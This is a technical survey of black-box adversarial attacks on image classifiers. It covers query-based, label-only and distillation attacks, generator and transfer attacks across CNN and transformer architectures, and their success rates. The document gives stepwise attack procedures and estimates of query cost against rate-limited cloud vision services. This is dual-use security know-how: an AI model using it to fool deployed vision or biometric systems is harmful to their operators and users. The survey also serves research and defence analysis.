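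A trained generator can also supply a first guess that a query attack then refines. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) combines score queries with a pretrained diffusion model and uses 360 or 720 queries per image. In its simplified example, a transfer attack that never queried the victim model fooled it in 29% of runs. An attack that estimated the victim's gradient from eight queries per step succeeded in only 10%, because each step of the diffusion model pulled the sample back towards its original class. The paper's own two attacks succeeded in 100% and 49% of runs. This is a toy problem, but it shows that feedback from the victim is of little use if another part of the attack undoes the changes.

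### When scores beat gradients

Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on the k-winners-take-all defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a wider gap when they attacked an MNIST classifier, trained on L-infinity adversarial examples, with an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD left 69.2% of digits correctly classified after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts. A single run of Square Attack left 2.4%.

An attacker with the weights could have run Square Attack too, so the extra access did no harm in itself.

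An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can do nearly as well as one with white-box access, even when PGD doesn't fail so badly, if queries are unlimited. Against the same kind of MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack known at the time. AdvGAN, which used gradients to train its generator, left 88.93% on a public network with this defence. But Square Attack used up to a million queries per image, in 50 restarts of up to 20,000 each.

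### Copying the victim

An attacker can also spend queries on a copy of the victim and train a generator against that. The AdvGAN paper does this by distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The simpler version, static distillation, has four steps:

1. Collect images that the victim did not train on.
2. Query the victim b on each image x and record its output probabilities, b(x).
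3. Train a local network f to give the same outputs, by minimising the cross-entropy H(f(x), b(x)).
4. Train the generator against f, as if f were the victim.

The copy learns to agree with the victim on ordinary images. The generator then pushes images into regions where the copy has never had an answer from the victim, and the two networks can disagree there. Dynamic distillation corrects the copy as training goes on. Each round works as follows:

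1. Hold the copy fixed and update the generator (and AdvGAN's discriminator) against it.
2. Run the generator G on the training images and query the victim on the results.
3. Update the copy to match the victim on both the original and the altered images, by minimising the average of H(f(x), b(x)) + H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x))).

If the generator finds a weakness that only the copy has, the victim's outputs reveal it, and the next update to the copy removes it.

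The results cover three MNIST classifiers and two for CIFAR-10, with L-infinity budgets of 0.3 (on a 0 to 1 scale) and 8/255.

| Victim | Accuracy, no attack | Success, static | Success, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

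The copy used model C's architecture, and static distillation worked best on model C. The gap between the easiest and hardest MNIST victims was 57 points with static distillation and only 4 with dynamic distillation. So a mismatch in architecture seems to matter much less when the copy keeps training on the victim's outputs for the generator's images. The evidence comes from only three victims, which may differ in other ways.

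The paper says that this attack does not depend on transfer. That is a slight overstatement, because the generator gets all its gradients from the copy and its images must then fool the victim. Dynamic distillation makes transfer easier by keeping the copy accurate on the images the generator produces.

With distillation, the attacker makes all the queries during training. For example, training on 10,000 images for 50 rounds takes 500,000 queries for the altered images and another 10,000 for the originals. A search that averages 100 queries per image would reach the same total after 5,100 images. Beyond that, the generator uses fewer queries overall because it needs none after training.

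Baluja and Fischer suggested, but did not try, training the generator without a copy of the victim. The attacker would send the generator's images to the victim, turn the victim's output into a reward, and update the generator by reinforcement learning.

### Labels only

If the victim returns only its top label, most small changes to an image produce no visible effect. The attacker learns something only near the decision boundary, where the label changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, search along that boundary:

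1. Start from an image that the victim already misclassifies. For an untargeted attack, blend the original with random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, take any image of the target class.
2. Run a binary search on the line between this image and the original, to find a point just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
3. Add B small random vectors to that point, one at a time, and query the victim on each result.
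4. Average the vectors, counting those that gave a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the misclassified region.
5. Take a step in that direction. If the step loses the wrong label, halve it until the label holds.
6. Return to step 2. The new binary search usually ends closer to the original.

B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. The table gives the median L-infinity distance on the 0 to 255 scale for 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Boundary Attack, an earlier method, makes random moves and rejects any that stop the image from getting the wrong label. It doesn't use the rejected moves to estimate a direction.

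| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 67 | 60 | 8 |
| HopSkipJump | untargeted | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | targeted | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | 84 | 56 | 23 |

At the common perturbation budget of 16/255, HopSkipJump needed about 1,000 queries to fool ResNet-50 on half of the images. For targeted attacks, 20,000 queries were not enough. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 at a slightly smaller budget, so access to the model's scores reduced the number of queries by roughly a factor of a hundred. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a similar gap, with dozens of queries for strong score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

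Architecture had little effect in Chen and colleagues' tests, where attacks on a ResNet and a DenseNet trained on the same small photographs needed similar numbers of queries. But both are convolutional networks with many shortcuts between layers, so this result doesn't contradict the wider differences that Zheng and colleagues found.

More recent attacks search over directions instead of points. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, look for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest. Measuring the distance in one direction takes a whole binary search, but one query is enough to tell whether a slightly different direction is better. The attacker tests the new direction at the current distance, and if the label is still wrong, the boundary in that direction is nearer.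 ARS-OPT, the method they propose, adds momentum and estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. ARS-OPT and a version that uses surrogates were more query-efficient than 13 earlier label-only attacks.

Their analysis also helps to explain why labels are so much more expensive than scores. With q directions at right angles, knowing only whether each one helps or hurts captures on average

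(1 + (q − 1)·2/π) / n

of the gradient's squared length. For large q that is about 64% of the q/n that exact differences capture. Losing the exact values therefore can't account for a hundredfold gap. A more likely cause is that a label-only attack has to start from a heavily altered image and spend queries returning to the boundary in every round.

The same formula shows how many queries a surrogate can save. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the true gradient, using it as one of the directions captures 1% of the true gradient's squared length. At 224×224, random directions would need about 2,400 queries to capture as much.

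### Choosing among trained generators

Nakka and Alahi use label queries in a much simpler way. The attacker tries NAT's 40 single-neuron generators in a fixed order and stops when the victim's label changes. The table gives fooling rates at a budget of 10 queries.

| Victims | Best older generator, one query | NAT, one query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
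| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Nakka and Alahi say the gain takes fewer than ten queries, but they report figures for exactly ten. On ResNet-152, ten queries changed 97.1% of labels. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was still larger than theirs after 1,000 queries. The two tests used different images and victim models, but the hundredfold difference in queries is too large for that to explain all of it.

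Each extra query helps less, and the rates level off after about 20 queries. The attacker tries the generators in a fixed order and uses the victim's answers only to decide when to stop, so a failed attempt doesn't affect which generator comes next. Nakka and Alahi suggest a gating mechanism to choose among the generators as future work. An attacker could also pass a successful image to a boundary search to shrink its perturbation, or start that search from a generator's output instead of noise.

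### No contact with the victim

An attacker with no access to the target model builds the images on a surrogate and hopes they transfer to the target. Wang and colleagues class attacks that use trained generators as one of six kinds of transfer attack. Transfer attacks need no queries, but the attacker can't tell which images have worked or correct those that haven't.

Defenders are uncertain too, because they don't know which surrogate an attacker will use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose testing a chosen few. They select surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same set of images:

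1. For each network, record the internal responses to every image and compute how similar each pair of images looks to that network.
2. Compare the two resulting tables of similarities, which gives a score from 0 to 1.
3. Choose at least one surrogate with a high score relative to the victim, for instance above 0.55, and at least one with a low score, for instance below 0.35. Use more than two in total, and preferably five or more.
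4. Attack the victim with images from each surrogate, and estimate the overall risk by regression.

The dissimilar surrogates are meant to find weaknesses that similar ones would miss. The plan is sensible, but it includes no experiments or fitted regression. The suggested thresholds are also close to the ends of the range for convolutional networks, where most pairs score between 0.32 and 0.57, so few surrogates may qualify. An attacker will use the best surrogate available, so an average over surrogates could understate the risk. Part of the case for infeasibility is also weak, because it relies on a proof that fitting a certain classifier to data with outliers is computationally hard, which is a different problem from testing for transferred attacks.

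### No knowledge of the training data or labels

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tested this level of access, where the attacker has no network trained on the kind of data the target classifiers use. It trained generators against a chest X-ray network, and they fooled ImageNet classifiers more often than plain noise did, though sometimes only by a small margin.

Nakka and Alahi tested an easier version. They trained their generators on ImageNet against VGG-16, and the nine victims distinguished species of bird, types of aircraft or models of car. The victims' average accuracy was 90.8% without an attack, 40.9% after one query, 18.0% after ten and 12.4% after 40. Older single generators left accuracy between 44% and 71%. The two weakest were trained with losses on the surrogate's output, which involve its ImageNet classes. The others disrupted internal features,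 which victims with different labels are more likely to share.

### Access to deployed systems

Researchers disagree about which of these cases is the most realistic. Chen and colleagues favour label-only access, and Xu and colleagues agree, because cloud vision services and biometric systems often return only a decision. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls query attacks the most realistic, whether they use scores or labels. Wang and colleagues and Cox and Bunzel emphasise transfer, which needs no interaction with the victim while the attacker builds the image. Which case is most realistic depends on the system. A public image-recognition service accepts thousands of queries from anyone, while a door lock with a camera may allow three attempts. If a company deploys a public network unchanged, anyone who identifies it has white-box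 access.

A query rate limit does little to protect a single image. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, an attack using 20,000 queries per image would have taken 11 minutes for one image and almost eight days for 1,000. For 1,000 images, Square Attack would have taken about 41 minutes at its ResNet-50 average of 73 queries per image, and NAT would have taken under six minutes at ten queries per image.

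The owner can also withhold the scores or, as *Random Logit Scaling* proposes, alter them. Neither defense affects a label-only attack if the top label stays the same. Stateful detection looks for runs of nearly identical queries from one user, and a label-only attack can send tens of thousands of these. It should be less effective against NAT, which sends at most 40 versions of an image. Dynamic distillation spreads its queries over many images, but it sends a slightly altered copy of each one in every round, so a detector with a long enough memory could detect the repetition.

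## How success changes from one classifier architecture to another

An attacker who can't query the victim has to rely on transfer, which varies greatly with the classifiers involved. Baluja and Fischer made the first measurements of transfer for generators, using five digit classifiers trained on the same data with different starting weights and, in most cases, different layers.

### Five digit classifiers

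The researchers first trained generators against one classifier, the primary, and tested the altered digits on the other four. They then trained new generators against three classifiers at once. The table shows the share of altered digits that each classifier assigned the target label, and an asterisk marks the classifiers used in training. The constant β sets the penalty for changing the image.

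| Classifier | Layers | One in training, β = 0.005 | Three in training, β = 0.005 | Three in training, β = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | two 5×5 convolutions, two fully connected | 82.5%* | 93.6%* | 89.9%* |
| Alternate 0 | same as the primary | 15.7% | 34.7% | 37.9% |
| Alternate 1 | three 4×4 convolutions, two fully connected | 16.1% | 88.1%* | 83.9%* |
| Alternate 2 | three 3×3 convolutions, two fully connected | 7.7% | 82.7%* | 78.7%* |
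| Alternate 3 | one 3×3 convolution, three fully connected | 28.9% | 64.1% | 70.2% |

Generators trained on one classifier lost most of their strength against all the others. Sharing the primary's architecture did not make a classifier easier to fool, since Alternate 0, which shares it, resisted the attacks about as well as Alternate 1 and much better than Alternate 3. Even a 7.7% error rate on altered digits is real transfer, because these classifiers mislabel at most 1.5% of unaltered digits.

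Training against three classifiers more than doubled success on the two unseen ones, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. The heavier distance penalty raised these rates further, to 37.9% and 70.2%, but lowered success on all three training classifiers. Xie and colleagues later found, similarly, that a smaller training limit made their generator transfer better.

The paper attributes the results in the first column of figures to the generator design that ends in a fully connected layer, but that design scores 77.7% on the primary classifier elsewhere, and the 82.5% matches the design that ends in deconvolutions. The three-classifier generators carry the same label, so the comparison may mix two designs. The designs scored within five points of each other on the primary classifier, so a mix-up probably doesn't explain a doubling, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

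### From VGG to ResNet and back

Transfer between two architectures can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tested this on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at a budget of 10. The table gives fooling rates for its generators, trained on three kinds of image, and for the iterative universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

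| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Generator, paintings | 99.6% | 99.0% | 47.9% |
| VGG-16 | Generator, comics | 99.8% | 99.6% | 58.2% |
| VGG-16 | Generator, ImageNet | 99.8% | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| VGG-16 | Universal perturbation | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, paintings | 87.0% | 85.9% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, comics | 88.9% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
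| ResNet-152 | Generator, ImageNet | 95.4% | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Universal perturbation | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

Generators trained on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 48% to 58% of images, while those trained on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 87% to 95%. Success rates barely dropped between VGG-16 and VGG-19, whereas with the digit classifiers they dropped even between models with identical architectures.

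The direction of the asymmetry depends on the attack as well as on the two classifiers, so VGG-16 is not simply easier to fool. The generators transferred better from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 than in the other direction, but the universal perturbations did the opposite, with success rates of 63.4% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 47.0% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. The VGG-16 universal perturbation also beat all three VGG-16 generators on ResNet-152, despite being over 20 points weaker than they were on VGG-16 itself.

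Generators can also fool some ResNets easily. With the larger perturbation budget of 16, a generator trained on paintings to fool Inception-v3 fooled a later version of ResNet-152 on 98.9% of 1,000 images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum FGSM succeeded on 38.7%, and the best per-image attack in the comparison succeeded on 59.2%.

### One benchmark for eight architectures

Papers usually differ in the images, the budget and the victim's weights as well as the architecture. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark holds the first three fixed. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at 224×224, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, unless stated otherwise, ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

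Eight of the victims had ordinary training. Four are convolutional: ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones. The other four use self-attention. They are ViT (the original vision transformer), Swin, PiT, which adds pooling to ViT, and Visformer, which combines attention with convolutions. (The benchmark also includes five defences, which behave differently enough to need separate treatment.)

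The table compares two gradient attacks, four generators and OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark that doesn't use a generator. CDTP is the generator with the relativistic loss, LTP is Nakka and Salzmann's feature-based generator, and dSVA is the one Wu and colleagues trained on self-supervised transformers. GE-AdvGAN is based on AdvGAN, but it edits the gradients used to train the generator, using copies of the image with altered frequency content.

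| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | gradient | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Momentum FGSM | gradient | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| CDTP | generator | 97.1% | 99.2% | 38.3% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| LTP | generator | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | generator | 68.1% | 90.1% | 18.1% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
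| dSVA | generator | 68.0% | 90.3% | 56.3% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| OPS | gradient, transformed inputs | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

Iterative FGSM nearly always succeeds on its own surrogate model, but its success rate on ViT is only 7.5%. That rate includes some images that ViT would misclassify even without an attack, because the benchmark counts those mistakes as successes.

LTP scored between 98.4% and 99.8% on all four convolutional classifiers, but its scores on the four attention-based classifiers varied by 45 points. It scored 98.4% on Visformer, the highest figure for that classifier in the benchmark, but only 69.7% on PiT and 53.5% on ViT. Knowing that a classifier is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict whether a generator will work against it.

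Generators do not always beat gradient attacks. GE-AdvGAN did slightly worse than momentum FGSM on Swin and was less than four points ahead of it on ViT.

Some of the differences between generators may come from their surrogates. Wang and colleagues name the surrogates for their gradient attacks but not for each generator. Both of dSVA's surrogates were transformers, so its 68.0% on ResNet-50 is a transfer result. GE-AdvGAN did 22 points better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 was probably not its surrogate.

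dSVA's results also look weaker here than in its own paper. Its average over the eight ordinarily trained victims is about 69%, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 79% over 12 victims at a smaller budget of 10. The victims are different, and the success measures are too, so this isn't a failed replication. It does suggest that an average over a list of victims depends a good deal on who made the list.

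### OPS and the generators

OPS combines gradients from many randomly perturbed and transformed copies of the image. It scores about the same as LTP on VGG-16 and Visformer, and two points higher on Swin. On PiT it scores 95.3%, almost 26 points higher than LTP, and on ViT it scores 37 points higher.

Besides OPS, at least seven attacks that use a ResNet-50 surrogate and no generator beat LTP on ViT, with scores from 54.3% to 75.3%. LTP is therefore as good as any available attack against convolutional networks and Visformer, but fairly ordinary against ViT.

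This comparison is between methods from different categories, which Wang and colleagues advise against. The benchmark doesn't include a generator trained with OPS-style transformations, which might do better than either method alone. Its tables also omit the amount of computation each method needs, which would favour LTP for an attacker with a million images.

### When a stronger attack transfers less

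An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its success on other models. In the benchmark, single-step FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, only half as often as the ten-step version, but it fools all seven other ordinarily trained models more often, including VGG-16 (54.6% against 36.5%) and ViT (11.9% against 7.5%).

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Ten-step PGD cut VGG-16's accuracy from 98% to about 1%, and FGSM cut it to about 18%. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network, FGSM did more damage, lowering accuracy from 90% to about 77%, while PGD lowered it to about 83%.

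They then attacked classifiers that aren't deep networks. These classifiers receive a hand-designed summary of the image, which records the directions of edges in small cells. The attacks still reduced accuracy, although the authors had expected that the coarse summary might filter out the perturbation. With the most resistant version of the summary and a perturbation budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a kernel support vector machine from 86.2% to 59.8%, and PGD reduced it to 73.0%. FGSM was the stronger attack in all 32 combinations of four classical classifiers and eight settings.

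The exact figures deserve little weight because the experiment used one surrogate, had no repeated runs, and measured accuracy on images the classifiers had trained on. The consistent ordering is more convincing, especially alongside the benchmark.

Running PGD for more steps doesn't improve transfer between architectures much. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 surrogate with 10, 20 and 40 steps. The success rates on MobileNet were 36.6%, 38.7% and 38.4%, and those on ViT stayed between 4.2% and 4.5%.

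Attackers can still benefit from taking more than one step. Momentum FGSM, which also takes ten steps, transfers better than single-step FGSM to all seven of those victims. How the attacker uses the extra steps seems to matter more than how many there are.

### Transformers as surrogates

The benchmark contains enough attacks to examine transfer in the opposite direction, from ViT to convolutional networks. They belong to a category of attacks that alter the surrogate or how gradients flow back through it. Excluding five that trained their own surrogates, the category has 13 attacks that used ResNet-50 and nine that used ViT. The table gives the median success rate for each group.

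| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.6% | 85.3% | 26.1% | 48.5% | 47.4% |
| ViT | 51.6% | 79.7% | 99.8% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

Transfer from ViT to ResNet-50 was about twice as successful as transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT. The ViT attacks also did better than the ResNet-50 attacks on Visformer and Swin, and only about six points worse on VGG-16. On these figures, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would do better to start from ViT.

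The two groups contain different attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate. Many of the ViT methods exploit features that ResNet-50 doesn't have, such as attention maps and patches. Running the same attack from both surrogates would be a cleaner test.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison of older generators, switching from a convolutional surrogate to a vision transformer trained with labels strengthened attacks that used the relativistic loss but badly weakened those that used BIA's feature loss. A transformer surrogate therefore doesn't always help.

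In the ViT row, seven of the nine attacks fooled VGG-16 more often than Swin, even though Swin shares self-attention with the surrogate. In the most extreme case, the rates were 87.0% on VGG-16 and 8.4% on Swin. dSVA showed a similar pattern, scoring about 90% on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 but no more than 66.1% on any attention-based victim.

A similar pattern appears in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Liu and colleagues scored victims by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. A momentum attack using Segformer, a transformer, as the surrogate lowered the scores of eight convolutional networks from 72–80 to 16–27. It lowered the score of Setr, another transformer, only from 78 to 39. The attack also lowered Setr's score to 39 when the surrogate was FCN, a convolutional network,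 so using a transformer surrogate gave no advantage against Setr.

Attack success can therefore depend more on how hard the victim is to fool than on how closely it resembles the surrogate. Similarity still has some effect, since the ViT attacks succeeded much more often on Swin than the ResNet-50 attacks did.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who is unsure about the victim model can attack several surrogates together. Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, all convolutional. The first row below repeats the results for momentum FGSM on ResNet-50 alone.

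| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum FGSM, one surrogate | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Simple ensemble | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| AdaEA, adaptive weights | 32.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| SVRE, variance reduction | 31.5% | 49.7% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| CWA, flatness and alignment | 23.9% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| MBA, sampled weights | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% |

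The simple ensemble more than doubled attack success on all four attention-based victim models, although it included neither these models nor related ones. ViT remained by far the hardest to fool.

In Wang and colleagues' results, AdaEA and SVRE perform about as well as the simple ensemble on these victim models, and CWA performs clearly worse. This gives little support to their conclusion that methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform plain averaging.

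MBA is the exception. It fine-tunes a surrogate once to sample many slightly different sets of weights, then attacks the samples together. It reached 53.7% on ViT, about the same as LTP. According to the caption, every attack used all four surrogates, but this may be wrong, because Ghost Networks, another method in the same table, scored only 51.6% on Inception-v3, which is very low for a surrogate it supposedly had full access to.

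Extra surrogates require more memory and time. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), going from three surrogates to four raised a momentum attack's success on VGG-19 from 75.0% to 78.9%, on ViT-B from 27.1% to 29.9%, and on Swin-B from 28.5% to 33.9%. Memory use rose from 13.3 to 18.4 gigabytes. The paper's alternative keeps four surrogates available but uses only some of them at each step. With three per step, it matched the full ensemble to within about half a point on all three victims and needed only 13.3 gigabytes. With two per step, it took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4 and lost at most 1.2 points on any victim.

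*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested larger ensembles and found that success rose with the number of surrogates on seven victims, including Swin and ConvNeXt. With only a few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which ones were used. A comparison of two ensemble methods on a single set of four classifiers, like the one above, may therefore partly reflect the choice of those four.

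All of these are per-image attacks. There is less evidence for generators, but Baluja and Fischer's results with three classifiers and dSVA's results with two transformers suggest the same conclusion.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted success falls even more sharply when the attack moves from one architecture to another. The benchmark tested three targeted generators, TTP, M3D and AIM. AIM feeds its generator information from an example image of the target class. The table also includes two gradient attacks that transform the image, OPS and L2T. L2T learns which combination of transformations to use at each step.

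| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | generator | 71.1% | 71.8% | 8.0% | 47.8% | 30.5% |
| M3D | generator | 88.5% | 89.2% | 32.5% | 76.4% | 60.5% |
| AIM | generator | 69.4% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 40.4% | 24.6% |
| L2T | gradient | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 93.6% | 84.3% |
| OPS | gradient | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 34.3% | 24.8% |

M3D had the highest success rate on every victim classifier here. It beat TTP by about 17 percentage points on VGG-16 and succeeded four times as often as TTP on ViT. Its own rate still fell from 89.2% on VGG-16 to 32.5% on ViT. Classifiers almost never give an unaltered image the target label, so these rates, unlike the untargeted ones, include almost no successes that would have happened without the attack.

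OPS, which led the untargeted results, scored only 13.0% on ViT and 19.7% on VGG-16. L2T was the strongest attack overall, beating M3D by 9 points on ViT and 24 on Swin, although M3D scored higher on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues rank Everywhere Attack first among image-transforming attacks, but L2T scores higher on every victim in this table. The best attack depends on both the goal and the victim.

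Simple ensembles didn't help with targeted attacks either. Wang and colleagues don't name the surrogates for this test, but the simple ensemble scored about 99% on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, so it presumably included those three. Its best result on the attention-based victims was 0.9%, and it never succeeded on ViT. MBA did far better, with 14.8% on ViT and 52.3% on Swin. Some of the other ensemble results look like badly tuned runs. For example, SVRE reached only 9.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 98.8% in the untargeted test.

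### Results from later in 2026

*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March, reports its biggest gains on attention-based victims. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its attack had an average success rate of 86.5% over ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, 13.7 points above the best earlier attack in its comparison (72.8%). In the February benchmark, LTP and OPS had corresponding averages of 78.9% and 94.8%. The new attack can also exceed its nominal budget of 16/255, so the paper's claim that it is the strongest transfer attack on these architectures looks doubtful.

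BMAT, the attack that Liu and colleagues published in August, also searches separately for each image. It learns a good starting perturbation while adjusting the surrogate's weights to resist the attack, which keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on one set of weights. The table shows what BMAT added to a momentum attack with randomly resized inputs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The convolutional group has four victim models, and the transformer group has ViT, Visformer and Swin.

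| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum with resizing | 56.0% | 27.6% | 0.35 |
| With BMAT, ResNet-50 only | 68.6% | 30.7% | 1.62 |
| With BMAT, plus Inception-v3 | 65.7% | 32.4% | 1.56 |

These rates are not comparable with those in the February benchmark, because even plain momentum FGSM scores lower in Liu and colleagues' tests (7.5% on ViT, against 14.5% in the benchmark). In their tests, BMAT improved transfer to both groups but widened the gap between them from 28 points to 38 with ResNet-50 alone, and to 33 with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 together.

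## Why an attack depends on the architecture it was built on

An attack's success rate often drops when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some supported by experiments that change one part of the surrogate or the attack, and others only by correlations. Most of the experiments use attacks that search separately for each image, so it is less certain how far their results apply to trained generators.

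### Gradient alignment

Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and g the gradient of the victim's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by about δ·g. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε who has only the surrogate moves the image along ĝ, so δ = ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂ and

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε·‖g‖₂·cos(ĝ, g)

If the attack used the victim's own gradient, the rise would be ε·‖g‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after transfer. At a cosine of 0.1, the transferred attack needs a perturbation ten times as large to have the same effect, as long as the approximation holds.

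Under an L-infinity budget, the perturbation is δ = ε·sign(ĝ), so its effect depends on how often the signs of ĝ and g agree. If the entries of g all have the same size and the signs agree on a share q of them, the attack keeps 2q − 1 of the white-box effect. Agreement on 55% of pixel values, barely better than chance, keeps 10% of the effect. At a budget of 16/255, this is equivalent to a white-box attack at 1.6/255, which can be enough to fool an undefended classifier.

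Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the cosine formula and tested it on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small fully connected networks. When a surrogate's gradients were better aligned with a victim's, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attack came closer to the white-box attack. Tests on Android malware gave similar results.

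Demontis and colleagues also trained a simpler and a more complex version of each classifier, mostly by varying how strongly training penalised large weights. The simpler versions were better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data. Their loss also varied less when they were retrained on different samples, so an attack was less likely to exploit a pattern specific to one training set.

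These tests are weak evidence about modern architectures. None of the classifiers was convolutional, and the measure of complexity is only comparable within one type of classifier, so it can't be used to rank ResNet-50 against ViT. The formula also doesn't fully explain why transfer can be stronger in one direction. The cosine is the same both ways, so only the victim's properties, such as the size of its gradient, can make the two directions differ. Those properties should favour the same direction for every attack, but between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, generators transferred better in one direction and universal perturbations in the other.

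The formula doesn't account for how the gradient changes as the attack changes the image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, therefore also consider smoothness, which they measure by the largest curvature of the loss around an image. They prove a lower bound on transfer that rises with the alignment of the two gradients and the smoothness of the surrogate. They then train the surrogate in different ways, keeping its architecture fixed. The table gives untargeted success rates for PGD at 8/255 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

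| Surrogate's training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| CutMix, strong | 8.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 58.7% | 72.8% | 42.3% |
| Jacobian penalty | 68.5% | 87.0% | 67.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and Jacobian penalty | 76.6% | 93.6% | 73.1% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights whose loss stays low when they are shifted slightly. The Jacobian penalty discourages outputs that change a lot when the pixels change slightly.

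Attacks built on the same architecture fooled VGG-16 on anywhere from 9% to 77% of images, depending on how that architecture was trained. Some apparent differences between architectures may therefore come from how each is usually trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for example, that ViT's default training may have made it a weaker surrogate.

The training clearly caused these differences in transfer. The roles of smoothness and alignment are less certain, because each training method can change both at once.

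### Shared features

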